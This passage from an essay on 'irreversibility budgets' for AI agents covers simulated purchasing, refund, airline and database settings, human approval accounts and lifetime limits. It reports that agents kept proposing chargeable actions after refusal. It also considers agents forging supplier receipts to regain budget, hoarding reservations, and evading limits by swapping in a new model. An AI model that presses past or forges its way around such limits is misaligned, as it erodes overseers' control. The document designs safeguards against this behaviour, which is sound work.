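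### What a full budget blocks

The shared budget kept the purchasing company within its tolerance by blocking orders. Routine orders normally used about 85% of the budget, and all of them went through until the price alert. During the alert, only about 17 of the 125 extra orders (14%) went through. The budget was then empty, so the program blocked routine orders until the next refill, even though the agents placing them had done nothing unusual.

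Even with a budget of half the tolerance, 93% of routine orders went through. Larger budgets let through more of the extra orders, but budgets above one and a half times the tolerance also made excessive losses more likely. At double the tolerance, the company exceeded its limit in up to 33% of runs. Doubling the budget lets through as many orders as halving every charge, so it leaves almost no safety margin.

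The tolerance and the budget are therefore different numbers. Because the program charges more than the average loss, a company could set its budget somewhat above its tolerance and still be safe in this simulation. That would be unwise if one event could make all the orders harder to recover, because the higher budget uses some of the margin meant for such an event.

### Asking a person for more

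When the budget runs out, the program can refer an action to someone with the power to approve it. *The Irreversibility Budget* proposes recording such approvals in a separate account instead of raising the ordinary limit. In the simulation, an approver who could allow up to 50 extra actions a day restored routine work after the alert to 93% and added $75,000 of approved exposure. With the average loss of about $120,000 under the ordinary budget, the total is roughly $195,000, still below the tolerance.

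But the limit of 50 approvals does not guarantee this result. Fifty average orders lose about $200,000, which would bring the total to $320,000. The simulation also counts a run as exceeding the tolerance only if the excess was unapproved, so an approver who agreed to everything could lose the company any amount without the run counting as a failure. The separate account shows the approved losses, but someone still has to add them to the other losses and compare the total with what the company can bear.

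Approval risks becoming routine because blocked agents keep making requests. Chen gave three AI models a budget too small for the database changes they proposed. After the first refusal, each model proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 more chargeable actions per run, depending on the model and the task. In a version that referred refused deletions to a person, runs averaged 1.8 to 3.0 referrals. If fifty agents behaved like this at once, the approver would receive 90 to 150 requests and, to clear them in an hour, could spend only 24 to 40 seconds on each.

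The main benefit of limiting the number of approvals is that it forces the approver to choose between requests. The limit works better when requests arrive in a batch that shows the total loss if all of them go ahead. The approver can then approve the most valuable requests instead of the earliest.

### How much each budget releases

An approver also needs to know what a larger budget would allow. Chen measures this with a curve called the authority frontier. For each budget *B*, it gives

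released authority = weight of the actions that go ahead ÷ weight of all the actions proposed

averaged over many tasks. The weights count consequential actions, such as large payments, more heavily than minor ones. The table shows the budget per task needed to release a given share of authority in four settings.

| Setting | Half | Three-quarters | Nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customer refunds | 289 | 651 | 867 |
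| Recorded online retail tasks | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Recorded airline tasks | 1,014 | 2,150 | Not reached |
| Database changes | 6,457 | Not reached | Not reached |

Releasing half the authority takes about 22 times as much budget for database changes as for refunds. (Chen writes that the database setting never reached half within the budgets tested, but also reports a maximum of 55%, which supports the figure in the table.) A budget of 500 would let most refund work proceed but stop every chargeable database change, so a company cannot give all its agents the same budget.

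Chen attributes the spread to how irreversible the most serious actions are in each setting. That is plausible, since a deleted table can't be restored without a backup. But some of the 22-fold difference comes from caution in setting the charges, which include different safety margins. In Chen's other tests, the charge for deleting a table was about 6,360 units, nearly five times the $1,350 loss, while the charge for a $500 refund was only 675 units.

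An agent's authority often grows in jumps as its budget rises. In the database setting, raising the budget from 6,250 to 6,500 let agents carry out the destructive action in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. In the airline setting, the estimated loss rose fourteenfold between budgets of 500 and 750, because the larger budget allowed bookings. An approver who receives a request for a 4% increase should ask which new kinds of action it would permit.

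In the refund setting, a fixed cap on each action released 75% of the authority and lost $287 on average, while a budget of 700 released 77% and lost $147. This is encouraging, but the simulation contained only five scenarios, and Chen chose the losses in each.

### Paralysis and hoarding

Stopping an agent when its budget runs out may also cause permanent harm. For example, an agent that has used its budget on sales emails may be unable to warn customers about a dangerous product. Chen's refund simulation includes a cost for refusing a legitimate request, because otherwise a program that blocked everything would look perfect. Even with that cost, losses were lowest at the smallest budgets, but this result depends on how much a refused customer is worth.

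A company can keep working after its budget runs out. Its agents can continue with anything they can fully undo and prepare drafts of the rest for later approval. The company can also reserve part of the budget for named emergencies, such as safety warnings, and accept that this part will usually go unused. *The Irreversibility Budget* suggests slowing down before the budget runs out, for example by postponing low-value actions as it shrinks.

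An agent can also exhaust the budget by reserving room it never uses. About 32 reservations for typical orders would fill the purchasing company's budget for the day. An attacker who could not steal much money might still do this to stop everyone else's work. Making unused reservations expire helps only if the agent cannot immediately reserve the same room again, so the company also needs a cap on how much each agent can hold at once.

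### Earning room back

Some companies will want agents to regain part of their budget by doing good elsewhere. For permanent harm, this makes sense only if the benefit restores what the action damaged, and by definition nothing restores a residual loss. If the museum's agent could regain budget by raising donations, it could keep deleting records from the archive as long as it raised enough money, and the budget would no longer limit how many were lost. Offsets are more reasonable when both the loss and the gain are money, because a gain of $5,000 makes up for a loss of $5,000.

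Returning an overcharge is different, because it corrects an estimate. On average, the simulated orders lost less than half of what the program charged for them, so correcting the charges would free about $130,000 of a full budget. Chen's system uses the difference to set future charges instead of returning it to the agent. This is safe, but it wastes budget when the final loss is known. The company could return the difference once a supplier had confirmed the refund and could not withdraw the confirmation. The confirmation would have to come directly from the supplier, because an agent could otherwise forge receipts to gain more budget.

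### Refilling the budget

A budget that refills every period has a more basic weakness when the harm does not heal. In the simulation, an attacker spread a campaign over three periods, and 72% of it went through because the budget refilled at the start of each one. A single limit for all three periods together, set at one and a half times the tolerance, either shut work down or made no difference.

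The purchasing company could lose $250,000 on each of 250 trading days, or $62.5 million a year, without ever exceeding its daily tolerance. That may be acceptable, because the company also earns money every day, which replenishes its funds as breeding replenishes a whale population. A daily refill is then reasonable if the company can afford the annual total.

Refilling the budget each month does not bring back deleted records. If the museum has 12,000 records and lets its agents destroy 100 a month, none will remain after ten years, even though the agents will have stayed within their budget every month. A monthly limit is still useful because it keeps the agents from destroying thousands of records in one afternoon. But the museum also needs a lifetime limit, say 600 records, and the program should check both limits before each deletion. At the full monthly rate, the agents would reach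 the lifetime limit in six months.

The museum would then have to stop the deletions or knowingly accept a higher total. It could also accidentally bypass the limit by replacing the agent with a newer model and starting a new account for it. The lifetime account therefore has to be attached to the archive, so that losses caused by earlier agents still count against each new one.
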